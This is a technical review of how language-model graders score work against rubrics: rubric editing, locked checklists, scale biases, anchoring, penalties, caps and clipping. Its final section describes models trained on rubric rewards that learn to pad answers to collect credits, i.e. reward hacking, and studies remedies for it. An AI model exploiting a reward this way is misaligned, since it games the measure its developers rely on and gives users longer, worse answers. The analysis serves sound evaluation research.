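Pu and colleagues automated the rewriting of the rubric. They treat a score as a series of yes-or-no decisions at the boundaries between neighbouring scores. A six-point scale has five boundaries, and a grader that gives a 4 to an essay that deserves a 3 is wrong only at the boundary between 3 and 4. For any change to the rubric, they measure the share of wrong decisions at each boundary that it makes right (correction) and the share of right decisions that it makes wrong (degradation).

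In their example, an edit that fixes 6 of 20 wrong decisions and spoils 2 of 80 right ones has a correction rate of 0.30 and a degradation rate of 0.025, for a net gain of four decisions. An edit that fixed 14 and spoiled 10 would have the same net gain, and so the same overall accuracy, but ten essays would lose a correct score. The difference matters to anyone trying to lower scores, because a stricter rule for a 4 can easily pull down essays that deserve one.

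In each round, the system picks a group of errors, such as essays scored too high at the boundary between 3 and 4. A language model proposes five small edits to the rubric. Prediction models trained on the results of earlier edits estimate the effect of each new one, and the system tests only the most promising. It keeps that edit only if it also works on human-scored answers the system has not yet used. The system still uses rejected edits to train the prediction models.

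The acceptance rule requires confidence that the edit corrects at least 80% of the targeted errors and spoils no more than 8% of the right decisions at each protected boundary. Fixing 16 of 20 errors is exactly 80%, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 60%. Even if the edit fixes every error and spoils no right decisions, the system needs at least 14 wrong decisions and 36 right ones to reach 95% confidence for each requirement. The actual minimum is higher because the method divides its allowance for error among several requirements.

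These checks are difficult for rare scores. Pu and colleagues set aside 1,500 essays for them. An even split over five rounds gives each round 300 essays, of which about 22 deserve a 1 and two or three deserve a 6. Only essays the grader gets wrong can support an edit, so even a good correction for the worst essays may lack the evidence to pass.

After five rounds, GPT-5-mini matched the human score exactly on 46.7% of the test essays, up from 18.2% with the original rubric. The best competing method reached 24.1%. Two older open models also improved, from 12.5% to 34.9% and from 22.2% to 38.9%. On short answers, the method had less of an advantage, and some competing methods did better. For example, GPT-5-mini reached 81.2% with this method on one set of teachers' answers, while a method that writes new guidelines from grading mistakes reached 82.9%.

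The essay gains look less dramatic when compared with a grader that gave every essay a 3, which would have been right 36.7% of the time, twice as often as GPT-5-mini at the start. The starting rubric was also a shortened one, in which the whole description of a 4 was "Adequate mastery with lapses in quality." With the improved rubric, GPT-5-mini's QWK (the agreement measure that penalises large misses most) was 0.451. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 0.458 on essays from the same collection, using the official rubric with no editing. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from restoring detail the short rubric lacked.

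The edits that the system selected corrected an average of 16.2% of the targeted errors, far below the 80% that the acceptance rule requires. Many of these edits seem unlikely to have met that rule, so the size of the gain needs independent confirmation.

The two ideas behind the method are still useful. One is to count the scores an edit spoils as well as those it fixes. When Pu and colleagues replaced the strict acceptance rule with a simple check of the observed results, QWK rose slightly, from 0.451 to 0.460, but degradation rose from 3.2% to 7.8%. The other is to test an edit together with the rest of the rubric, because a sentence that improved one rubric may damage another. In one of their examples, an edit raised accuracy from 27.4% to 33.6% when it followed a certain earlier change, but lowered it from 28.6% to 25.4% when it followed a different one.

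### Locked rubrics and required quotations

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* presents RULERS, a method that fixes the interpretation of the rubric before grading starts. A language model first turns the rubric into a set of qualities, short level descriptions and a checklist. For the school essays, this produced four qualities (position, evidence, organisation and language) and 20 checklist items. The program saves the result with a digital fingerprint, so anyone can detect later changes, and uses it unchanged for every essay.

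The grader then marks each checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). It must support its judgements with word-for-word quotations, and a program checks that each quotation occurs in the essay. For each quality, the grader also explains why the score is not one level higher or lower.

A formula turns the checklist into a score. Suppose one quality has five items, which the grader marks 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0. That is 6 points out of 10, or 0.6 of the range. On a 1–6 scale, the score is 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4. If both partly present items, the ones marked 1, turn out to be absent, the total falls to 4 out of 10 and the score to 3.

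The quotations make it harder for a grader to credit an essay with something that isn't there, but a grader can still quote a real passage and judge it wrongly. Graders also can't easily quote what an essay leaves out. RULERS handles some of these cases with longer passages or a short overall diagnosis, and lowers the grader's stated confidence when a criterion has no quotable evidence.

The last stage, calibration, uses 200 human-scored examples to fit the scores to those of human markers. A regression combines the scores for each quality with the length of the essay, the grader's confidence and a few similar signals into one number. The program then converts this number to a score by rank, so an essay whose number is higher than 90% of those in the calibration set receives the human score at the same rank. If most human scores are 2s and 3s, most final scores will be too. In a published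 example, an essay scored 4, 4, 3 and 3 on the four qualities received a 4 overall, the same as its human score.

RULERS agreed with human scores better than four other methods in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. On the school essays, it raised GPT-4o-mini's QWK from 0.458 with a plain rubric to 0.708. Part of this gain comes from calibration, since applying the same calibration to the plain-rubric scores raised their QWK to 0.541. Even this comparison gives RULERS an advantage, because its calibration also used essay length and confidence, while the plain method's used only the final score. Length can help predict human essay scores, as in the formula of Rangel and Davalos.

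Removing the locked checklist lowered QWK on the essays from 0.708 to 0.677, and removing the quotations lowered it to 0.683. Every version kept the information about length. Both drops are smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, about 0.04, but the same removals also lowered agreement on the other three tasks. The quotations may be useful mainly because a person can check them, though they may also improve accuracy slightly.

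Locking seems to make the results repeatable. Five checklists generated separately from the same essay rubric gave QWKs between 0.696 and 0.707. For summaries, where the rubric leaves more to judgement, the range was wider, from 0.353 to 0.406.

### When one plain rubric is enough

Dev and colleagues found that more elaborate rubrics often made graders worse. They had five models grade student essays, biology answers, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and chatbot replies to harmful requests. The simplest method was to give the model the original expert rubric, with its level descriptions, in a single prompt. The other methods were having a model write a more detailed rubric, judging each required item separately, splitting the rubric into weighted criteria, and using software to search for a better prompt.

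They measured the average size of the error as a share of the scale. On the essays, GPT-4o's error was 0.119 with the plain rubric, or about 0.6 points on the 1–6 scale. It was 0.125 with the more detailed rubric, 0.155 with the weighted criteria and 0.333 with the optimised prompt. On replies to harmful requests, the more detailed rubric raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.436. (One model in another study graded less accurately even with the full original rubric than without it.)

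Judging items separately helped some weaker models with long lists of requirements. On the biology answers, it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.120 to 0.144, but that difference could be due to chance.

This seems to contradict the RULERS results, but both studies show that splitting a rubric into items doesn't by itself bring essay scores closer to human ones. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* also tested a checklist method without quotations, and on the essays it did about as well as the plain rubric. With calibration, GPT-4o-mini's QWK was 0.546 using the checklist and 0.541 using the plain rubric.

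The data used for tuning also matter. RULERS used real human scores, whereas Dev and colleagues tuned their weighted criteria and optimised prompts on artificial examples. GPT-4.1 wrote these examples to match a target score, and a second model checked them. GPT-4.1 mini with weighted criteria had an error of 0.090 on 85 artificial essays and 0.142 on real ones. The two other models tested on both kinds of essay also had errors more than 50% higher on the real ones. Essays that a model writes to match a score are evidently easier to grade than essays pupils write.

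The RAND study's headline result, that plain rubrics cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing stronger models with weaker ones that had the same rubric, so it is not evidence for level descriptions. The tables also report only the size of errors, so they don't show whether the plain rubric lowered the scores of weak essays. They do show that a model with a plain rubric can match cheap human labour, since GPT-4.1's error on the essays was 3 percentage points lower than that of three office assistants without special training in writing.

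### Order, labels and the range of numbers

A grader's scores also depend on features of the scale unrelated to the work. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the level descriptions and changed only their presentation. Listing them from 5 to 1 instead of from 1 to 5 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores on one collection of 2,780 answers, and 46% of the scores from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Most of GPT-4o's changes were by a single point.

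Replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with the letters E to A changed 18% of GPT-4o's scores, and Roman numerals changed 17%. Changing the labels or the order mostly affected which answers got which score. The overall distribution didn't change much, except for Qwen3-8B, so reversing the scale doesn't fix generous grading. The effect on accuracy depended on the model. Roman numerals slightly improved GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on that collection and worsened Qwen3-32B's.

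The range of a scoring scale can change the average score. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 scales, then converted the results to 0–100. Common scales gave fairly similar averages. For answers to a set of difficult chat requests, the average was 97.4 on a 0–5 scale and 93.3 on both 0–10 and 0–100. On a scale from 0.74 to 1.48, it was 89.9.

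An unusual scoring scale can make a grader look stricter than it is. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, probably because 7.0 is a round number. That score converts to (7.0 − 6.2)/1.0 = 0.8, or 80 out of 100. On the 0–5 scale, the same model gave 78.9% of the answers the maximum, which converts to 100. The 6.2–7.2 scale therefore lowered the average without making the model judge the answers more harshly.

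The researchers then told the grader to give the maximum score for a fully correct or excellent response. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, 64.8% of mathematics scores had differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale, and this instruction cut that share to 3.2%. For the difficult chat requests, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. The grader also generally gave more top scores with the instruction than with a plain list of the permitted numbers. On the chat requests, the share of top scores was 24.2% with the instruction and 3.0% with the list.

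This could make an overly generous grader worse. Kim and colleagues measured consistency with the 0–5 scale, on which nearly four-fifths of the answers got full marks, rather than agreement with people. "Excellent" is also a vague word that a level description should replace. A narrower condition for the maximum score, such as answering a serious objection, might prevent undeserved top scores, but their experiment didn't test one.

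Models differ greatly in how sensitive they are to the score range. When Kim and colleagues switched from the 0–5 scale to 0.74–1.48, 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's. GPT-5-mini's scores generally shifted more between scales when the instructions were in Korean instead of English. The title of a 1991 survey-research paper, *Rating scales numeric values may change the meaning of scale labels*, indicates that people are subject to such effects too.

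An ordinary scale such as 1–5 or 0–10 avoids the worst of this. With any scale, the order, labels and range should stay fixed once someone has checked the grader against human scores, because a change to any of them can look like a change in the quality of the work.

### Scored examples and reference answers

A scored example is a piece of work shown to the grader with its correct score. It can convey things that are hard to put into words, such as how muddled a piece of work can be and still earn a 3. But the example's score can also influence the next score the grader gives, an effect called anchoring (a different sense of the word than in "behaviourally anchored"). Li and colleagues began their study after they added a single example of a 4-point answer to a grader for a financial advice system and noticed that the scores of unrelated answers shifted.

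A reference answer is a response to the same question that the grader is marking. Li and colleagues gave five models one reference answer at a time, with a score from 1 to 5. The full-mark answers came from the test collections. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the weaker ones, each checking the other's work against the level description. When the reference had a score between 1 and 4, several models, especially DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models, tended to give scores close to the reference's score. A full-mark reference didn't distort the scores in this way, and it produced the best agreement with human rankings.

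Adding a full-mark reference also changed 46% of GPT-4o's scores on the larger collection, and the average change across all answers was 0.56 points. A complete answer probably works as a list of what a response should contain, so the grader can identify what is missing and could lower the score for it. However, the better correlation doesn't show that weak answers received the right low scores.

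Graders need more than good examples, despite the success of a single full-mark reference. An excellent essay on another topic shows what a 5 looks like, but not what is missing from the essay being graded, so the grader still has to guess what earns a 2, as it did with the vague rubric. Anchoring may then push the guess upwards. Suppose the grader moves each score a quarter of the way towards the average score of its examples. If all the examples are 5s, an essay that would have received a 2 gets 2.75. If the examples run evenly from 1 to 5, their average is 3, and the same essay gets 2.25.

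In this simple model, even the balanced set slightly narrows the range of scores, since an essay that would have received a 4 gets a 3.75. Real anchoring is less regular, as the full-mark references show, but the arithmetic explains why adding a few bad examples to many good ones may not be enough.

A sensible set of scored examples for a 1–5 scale has at least one at every score, and more around the boundary that the grader most often gets wrong. Two markers should have agreed on each score. Some low-scoring examples should be long and fluent, and some high-scoring ones short and plain, or the grader may learn to reward length and polish. The examples should be in mixed order, and none should appear in the test that measures the grader's accuracy.

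Examples that cover the full score range don't guarantee accurate grading. In the clock-drawing study described earlier, 30 scored drawings helped GPT-5 recognise perfect clocks much more than they helped it recognise the worst ones. When Pu and colleagues added scored examples to the original rubric, all three of their graders scored essays less accurately. GPT-5-mini's share of exact matches fell from 18.2% to 14.4%, and its QWK fell from 0.136 to 0.102.

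On one set of science short answers, adding scored examples raised exact matches but lowered QWK for all three graders. GPT-5-mini's exact matches rose from 7.8% to 23.1%, while its QWK fell from 0.052 to 0.025. This could happen if the examples led the graders to give one common score more often. They would then match more human scores by chance but become worse at telling good answers from bad. A grader that gave every answer in this test a 2 would have matched 31% of the human scores, with a QWK of zero.

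A grader can also copy its examples too closely. In the RAND study, the prompt-optimising software drew its examples from the artificial ones that GPT-4.1 had written. With the optimised prompt, four of the five models had the same average error on the DNA-ordering records, 0.188. With the plain rubric, their errors had ranged from 0.038 to 0.060. The most likely explanation is that the optimised prompt led all four to give nearly every record the same score.

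To check whether a grader is copying scores from its examples, a tester can write a good essay using the topic and opening sentence of an example that scored 2, and a bad essay using those of an example that scored 5. If the new essays still score near 2 and 5, the grader is matching the surface of the examples. Pu and colleagues guard against a similar problem in rubrics by discarding any proposed rule that depends on the wording of one answer.

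### Writing, running and moving a rubric

Five qualities with five levels each need 25 descriptions, and markers should check all of them. Automated editing saves some of the writing but needs many human scores. Pu and colleagues set aside 1,500 scored essays for acceptance checks and 150 for tuning the predictions, and used up to 400 more to find errors and measure the effects of edits. RULERS needed 200, but it used about 4,800 tokens per essay with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 1,400 for the plain rubric. A plain rubric costs little to run. RAND estimated about 19 cents for GPT-4.1 to grade 47 essays.

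Scores can still depend on how the rubric is worded. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* compared an original rubric with two versions that kept its meaning, one reordered and one reworded. RULERS gave fairly stable results, but results from methods that used the rubric text directly tended to shift more. A teacher who rewords a sentence mid-term may therefore change the marks, and should first score a fixed set of essays with both versions.

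Rubrics also transfer poorly. A rule about explaining evidence does little to help mark a laboratory report, and RULERS needs a new checklist and a new calibration for each kind of task. Even on the same task, a format that helps one model can harm another, as the Roman numerals did. The scored examples may also need replacing for a new course, because work that earns a 3 in a first-year course may earn a 2 in a third-year one. Whenever the model or course changes, the grader's errors on weak, middling and strong work need to be measured again.

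## Subtracting points for faults and capping the score

Many newer rubrics list separate items instead of describing whole score levels. Each item names one thing a good answer should contain and is worth some points, and the score is the share of the points that the answer earns. If every item only adds points, an answer can lose points only by leaving something out. A false or dangerous sentence doesn't lower the score unless it contradicts something that earned a point, and it may even raise the score if part of it matches another item.

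A negative criterion is a rubric item that describes a fault and subtracts points when the fault is present. Rubrics with such criteria mostly use the formula

score = (points earned − penalties) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to take for a fever. The rubric gives 10 points for the correct maximum daily dose, 6 for warning that some cold remedies contain the same drug, and 4 for saying when to see a doctor. It subtracts 8 for saying that heavy drinking is safe with the drug.

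One answer gives the correct dose and the warning but adds that heavy drinking is safe. It earns 16 of 20 possible points and loses 8 for the false claim, so it scores 40%. A shorter answer that gives only the correct dose earns 10 points and scores 50%. Without the penalty, the dangerous answer would have scored 80% and ranked above the safe one.

Harmful or useless additions are common. In *Beyond Fluency*, Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models 31 questions about Saudi dialect and culture, such as what a friend means by a certain idiom. Human scorers recorded 466 errors, of which 115 were fabrications or irrelevant additions. A rubric that only awards points would have missed many of those 115.

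### Scores below zero

The formula can produce a negative score. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues allowed this on purpose, because an answer that is wrong and includes made-up claims misleads the reader, which is worse than being unhelpful. The lowest score they gave was −44.8%.

Some graders clip negative scores to zero. Here is what that does to three bad answers about paracetamol.

| Answer | Points earned | Penalty | Score | Clipped score |
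|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Says when to see a doctor, and that heavy drinking is safe | 4 | 8 | −20% | 0% |
| Says only that heavy drinking is safe | 0 | 8 | −40% | 0% |

After clipping, nobody can tell the useless answer from the dangerous ones. Further faults also become free once an answer has reached zero.

Clipping scores before averaging them, rather than after, can change how models rank. HealthBench, a 2025 collection of medical conversations from Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, lets single answers score below zero and clips only the average over all conversations. Suppose model A scores 80% and −60% on two questions, and model B scores 30% and 20%. If the program clips each score first, the −60% becomes 0, so A averages 40% and B 25%. If it averages first, A gets 10% and B still gets 25%, so A, the more dangerous model, drops from first place to second.

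In the Saudi results, Kimi K3 came first with an average of 53.1%, and GPT-5.6 came second with 52.6%. GPT-5.6 had three negative scores, of about −45%, −18% and −17%, while Kimi K3 had two, of about −21% and −6%. Clipping negative scores to zero would have helped GPT-5.6 the most, because it had the worst failures, and would have put it ahead of Kimi K3 by roughly 55.2% to 54.0%. Both gaps are tiny compared with how much each model's scores varied between questions, so neither ranking is firm.

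Subtracting points for faults can produce a negative score, such as −20%, which is awkward to report. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) has a sensible solution, which is to keep the unclipped score and limit it to a range such as 0–100 only when a report needs one.

Dividing by a larger number also avoids negative scores. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, divides by all the weights, including penalties. According to its text, an answer that earns every credit and avoids every fault should get 100, and one that earns no credit and commits every fault should get 0. On such a scale, avoiding a fault earns points. The paracetamol rubric has 28 points in total, so the dangerous answer gets 16/28, or 57%, and the short correct one gets 18/28, or 64%. The order is the same as before, but a blank answer now gets 8/28, or 29%, because it doesn't recommend alcohol.

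### How much one fault costs

A penalty that looks large on its own can have little effect in a long rubric. *MA-Bench* tests whether models can analyse a military situation before anyone plans an operation. Its ten rubrics contain 1,257 items, of which 157 are negative. Each of the most serious faults, such as presenting a moderately confident intelligence assessment as fact, subtracts 9 points. The positive weights total about 720 points per rubric on average, so such a fault lowers the score by little more than one percentage point. All the penalties together equal only about 15% of the positive points.

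The scoring guide describes a 9-point fault as "a wrong move partial credit must not offset". But the most important credits are also worth 9 points, so one of them fully offsets the fault. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues partly make up for this by also reporting the number of serious faults in each brief. The twenty models they tested averaged between three and five wrong moves per brief.

Rubric writers can check each penalty by dividing it by the sum of the positive weights. If a fault should turn an 80% answer into a 40% one and the positive weights add up to 720, the penalty must be 288 points. A penalty that large looks absurd next to credits of 2, 5 and 9, and a cap, discussed below, makes the intention clearer.

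Some graders make the penalty depend on how bad the fault is. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies its own scoring formula to the rubrics of DRACO, a set of 100 research questions. The grader rates every item from 0 (absent) to 4 (fully present). In the paper's example, two credits with weights of 10 and 5 are rated 4 and 2, which adds 40 + 10 = 50 points. A fault with a weight of 10 is rated 3, which subtracts 30. The maximum is 4 × 15 = 60, so the score is 20/60, or 33.3%. With a yes-or-no judgement, the fault would have subtracted 40, leaving a score of 16.7%.

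ResearchRubrics, a 2025 test of long research reports, uses a coarser version of the same idea. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) describes its grader as giving each item 0, 0.5 or 1. A fault that is partly present would then subtract half its weight from the score.

Rating a fault by degree works well for overstating the evidence, which a report can do a little or a lot, but less well for a wrong dose. It also lets a cautious grader rate an absent fault 1 out of 4, which would take 2 points from the paracetamol answer for something it didn't say.

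Benchmarks also differ in who decides what counts as a fault, and when. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues froze their list of negative criteria before the benchmark's grading began, so every model was graded against the same list, but faults that nobody foresaw lose no points. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues fixed only the credits in advance. Their scorers read each answer and then wrote penalties for the errors they found. This lets them penalize unforeseen faults, but the scorer chooses both the fault and the size of its penalty after seeing the answer, so a harsh scorer can give any answer a low score. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues have not yet published figures on how well different scorers agree.

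| Source | Work graded | Cost of one fault | Scores below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | Up to 10 points | Yes for single answers, no for the overall average |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Military briefs | 5 or 9 points | Yes |
| Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues | Answers about Saudi dialect | Set after reading the answer | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues, with DRACO's rubrics | Research answers | Depends on how fully the fault is present | Yes |
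| *MOREBENCH* | Moral reasoning | 1 to 3 points, with penalties in the divisor | No, by its text |

### Graders that penalise good answers

Negative criteria confuse graders because "met" means that the answer has a fault, whereas for a credit it means that the answer earned the points. A grader that reads a good answer may make the polarity error of marking every criterion as met, including the faults. The program then subtracts points that the answer should have kept.

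A grader may also make the opposite mistake and mark a fault as "not met" because the answer is bad. If it makes both mistakes on the paracetamol answers, the short correct one falls from 50% to 10%, and the dangerous one rises from 40% to 80%.

Even occasional polarity errors weaken a penalty. Suppose a fault carries an 8-point penalty and the grader reverses its verdict on a share p of negative criteria. On average, a clean answer then loses 8p points and a faulty one loses 8(1 − p), a gap of 8(1 − 2p). If p is 10%, the gap shrinks from 8 points to 6.4, and clean answers lose an average of 0.8 points for a fault they don't have. If p is 50%, clean and faulty answers lose the same amount on average, so the penalty no longer separates them.

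In *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use rubrics for Chinese legal questions that contain 12,337 items, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The grader judges one item at a time. They warn the grader in its prompt that some items describe bad behaviour and carry negative points. For these items, the grader should still decide whether the description fits the answer, "rather than evaluate whether the response is good".

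The prompt then gives two examples. In the first, a dismissed employee asks for help, and the answer sensibly suggests collecting evidence and consulting a lawyer or labour arbitration. The item is "provides clearly wrong or misleading legal information", and the correct verdict is "false" because the answer provides none. In the second, the item describes the writing as verbose, but the answer is concise, so the verdict is again "false". The grader never adds up points, which leaves less room for confusion.

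With this prompt, the grader agreed with three legal experts on 79% of items. Chen and colleagues didn't report agreement separately for negative items or test the prompt without the warning, so we don't know how much the warning helps. It seems worth including anyway, since it adds only a few lines of text.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had four trained military planners judge the same items as their grader, GPT-5.6, and the grader found faults more often. On 22 verdicts about the most serious faults, the majority of planners found the fault twice and the grader ten times. On 20 verdicts about lesser faults, the planners found five and the grader nine. The planners also agreed with one another less on negative items than on credits.

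The human graders blamed polarity in their notes, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then corrected 13 negative items that were worded in the wrong direction. The comparison predates that correction and covers few verdicts, so the final grader may do better.

That grader's output format makes the error more likely. It lists only the items a brief fails, and the program counts every unlisted item as passed. For a negative item, "passed" means that the fault is present. If the grader omits a fault that the brief avoided, the brief loses points for a fault it doesn't have. A safer format would have the grader list only the faults it finds, each with a quotation, so that unlisted faults deduct no points.

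A criterion that subtracts points should also be worded as a fault that a grader can look for, such as "Says that heavy drinking is safe". If it were worded as "Avoids unsafe advice about alcohol" and given a weight of −8, it would penalize answers that don't have the fault. Formulas can contain the same mistake. The one printed in *MOREBENCH* seems to raise the score when an answer has a fault, which contradicts the accompanying text.

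A demand for clear evidence also has opposite effects on credits and penalties. Under the *LEXRUBRIC* prompt, the grader must answer "false" if an item fits only after a lot of interpretation. In borderline cases, the grader therefore withholds points for a credit but also skips the deduction for a fault.

### Caps, and three versions of a legal rubric

A cap sets the highest score that work with a given fault can receive. A deduction of 40 percentage points and a cap at 40% both lower an 80% answer to 40%, but the deduction also lowers a 35% answer to −5%, while the cap leaves it at 35%. Good content elsewhere can't raise the score above the cap, so caps suit faults that spoil the whole answer, such as a lawyer arguing for the wrong client.

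False alarms are the main danger. Suppose a grader wrongly finds the fault in 5% of clean answers that deserve 80%. The cap lowers their average by only two points, but it halves the score of one student in twenty, from 80% to 40%. Capping may also give two answers the same score even if one is much better.

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *LEGALSCOPE* that caps are hard to set well. They turned 56 Chinese court judgments into 276 tasks, in each of which a model argues for or against the court's decision on one issue. GPT-5.5 graded each answer from 0 to 4 on three qualities: whether the cited law was relevant, whether the answer kept to its assigned side and the given facts, and whether the argument held up. The average of the three grades, multiplied by 25, gives a score out of 100.

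The rubric went through three versions. The original checklist gave high scores to many fluent answers that missed key requirements. A strict regrade removed the ceiling effect, but it sometimes scored answers with ordinary omissions as if the model had hardly answered at all. The final version dropped unnecessary caps on the whole answer's score and kept narrower ones. The table compares each version's average score with the 75.5 average that one lawyer gave the same 200 answers.

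| Rubric version | Share of scores that were 3 or 4 | Average on the 200 answers | Difference from the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 79.8% | 76.8 | +1.3 |
| Strict regrade | 40.0% | 56.3 | −19.2 |
| Final | 70.2% | 71.3 | −4.2 |

The checklist that Han and colleagues rejected as inflated came closest to the lawyer's average score, so that average is no reason to replace it. That doesn't make it the best rubric, because a rubric can match the average while compressing scores into a narrow range. The better test would be whether each version gave low scores to the answers that the lawyer scored low, but Han and colleagues don't report this comparison for the two earlier versions.

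The caps evidently didn't bring the grader close to expert judgement. Across 280 answers, the correlation between the final version's scores and the average of two lawyers' scores was 0.31. The grader gave GPT-5.4 Mini's answers an average of 91.7, while the lawyers gave them 76.7. It gave Gemini 3 Flash's answers an average of 70.8, while the lawyers gave them 82.5.

The final caps mostly affect one quality at a time:

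- If the answer cites no law, citation gets 0, but the other two qualities can keep limited credit.
- If no authority is identifiable, the score for keeping to the task can be at most 2.
- Serious fabrication limits the score for keeping to the task to 1.
- If the answer argues the wrong side, keeping to the task gets 0.
- If keeping to the task gets 0 for any reason, the argument can get at most 2, where an earlier rule forced it to 0.

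An answer that would have received 3, 4 and 3, or 83.3 out of 100, now gets 3, 0 and 2, or 41.7, because it argues for the wrong side. If the argument also had to get 0, the score would be 25. If the whole answer had to get 0, it would receive no credit for the relevant law it cited.

Narrow caps can also be too weak. An answer with serious fabrication can still score 4, 1 and 4, which is 75 out of 100 and slightly above the average for all models. In one real case, a model defending a court's refusal to order a new medical assessment claimed that the original assessors had reviewed all the outpatient and emergency records, a detail that wasn't in the task. Its answer scored 4, 1 and 3, or 66.7. A law firm that would never send out such a document needs a cap on the total score.

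Caps may also make scores less stable. Han and colleagues had the grader score 200 answers five times. The five scores stayed within one point of each other for 99.5% of answers on citation and on argument, but for only 75.5% on keeping to the task, where most of the severe caps apply. A likely reason is that a small difference in judging whether something counts as fabrication can move the score from 4 to 1, so it makes sense to have a person, or at least a second run of the grader, confirm a fault before a cap takes effect.

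### When the score trains a model

Developers also use rubric scores as the reward when they train models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A weakness in the rubric does more damage in training than in ordinary grading, because the model gradually learns to exploit it.

The obvious way to exploit a rubric of credits is to pad the answer, since each extra sentence may earn another credit and is very unlikely to lose one. *MOREBENCH* notes that wordier models tend to score higher on rubrics like HealthBench's, and it offers a second score that falls as answers get longer.

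Penalties for listed faults don't remove this advantage. *MA-Bench* has such penalties, yet the rank correlation between the average length of a model's briefs and its score was 0.70 when briefs could be any length. The correlation was 0.26 when the grader saw only the first 3,000 words.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical questions with a reward equal to the weighted share of rubric items its answer satisfied. Training raised this share from 22.6% to 35.7%, but it also made the answers nearly four times as long. Precision, the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct, fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. When GPT-5.4 compared answers without a rubric, it preferred the trained model's to the original model's only 3.1% of the time.

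Their remedy, published in October 2026, includes precision in the reward. A language model splits each answer into units of roughly one sentence and matches them to the rubric items they help satisfy. Each item is worth one credit, divided equally among its matching sentences. The grader sets a threshold for each answer, and a sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches that threshold. If three sentences repeat the same warning, each gets a third of a credit, so with a threshold of 0.5 none of them would count unless it also helped satisfy another item. The grader separately checks whether each sentence is factually correct.

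The reward combines precision P with coverage R:

reward = (1 + β²)·P·R ÷ (β²·P + R)

If β is 1, this is the harmonic mean, which stays low when either number is low. A larger β gives more weight to coverage. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, five of them necessary and correct, and covers 80% of the rubric. Then P = 0.5 and R = 0.8, and the reward with β = 1 is 0.62. If the model adds ten more sentences, only one of them useful, and coverage rises to 85%, the old reward rises from 0.80 to 0.85. The new reward drops from 0.62 to 0.44, because P falls to 6/20, or 0.3.

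| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% |
| Coverage and precision (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% |

Answers trained with the new reward were about 1.5 times as long as the original model's. (The paper's abstract compares 68.0% with 10.6%, but the 10.6% belongs to another method, which adds rubric items during training.) On science questions, rewarding coverage alone did less harm. There, 38.6% of the trained model's answers were preferred, and adding precision raised this to 61.5%.

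A simpler reward, in which a grader just picked the better of two answers overall, did almost as well by one measure. The trained model's answers won 65.4% of comparisons, though they covered less of the rubric. So the main benefit of Ryu and colleagues' method is that it keeps most of the coverage while avoiding the padding. Only language models judged the results, and human readers might see smaller differences.

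### Offsets that cancel and penalties that don't

Ryu and colleagues trained with GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, 16 in their case. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely.

This makes general leniency fairly harmless in training. If the grader adds the same number of points to every answer in the group, the average rises by the same amount, so each answer's difference from the average doesn't change. The table shows this for a group of three answers about paracetamol, giving each answer's score followed by its difference from the group average.

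| Answer | Correct scores | Grader 20 points too generous | No penalty in the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, warning and the claim about alcohol | 40 (+3.3) | 60 (+3.3) | 80 (+30) |
| Dose only | 50 (+13.3) | 70 (+13.3) | 50 (0) |
| When to see a doctor only | 20 (−16.7) | 40 (−16.7) | 20 (−30) |

The missing penalty doesn't cancel, because it applies to only one of the answers. Without it, training strongly favours the dangerous answer. Other errors that differ between answers, such as extra generosity towards long ones, don't cancel either. A grader's general generosity also fails to cancel if it pushes scores to the top of the scale, because the best answers then can't receive the full extra amount.

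Even with the penalty, the dangerous answer scores slightly above the average, so training makes it a little more likely. A penalty of 10 instead of 8 would lower its score to 30%, which is 3.3 points below the average. A penalty meant for training therefore has to outweigh the credits that tend to come with the fault.

A penalty also has no effect if every answer in the group contains the fault, because it lowers all their scores equally. Clipping negative scores to zero can also stop the model from learning which bad answers are worse, since scores of 0%, −20% and −40% all become 0%.

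Under standard GRPO, subtracting 8 points for a fault has the same effect within a group as giving 8 points for avoiding it. The second method raises every answer's total by 8 points, which GRPO cancels by subtracting the group's mean. It also increases the sum of the positive weights, which shrinks all the differences between answers by the same factor, but GRPO cancels this by dividing by the group's standard deviation.

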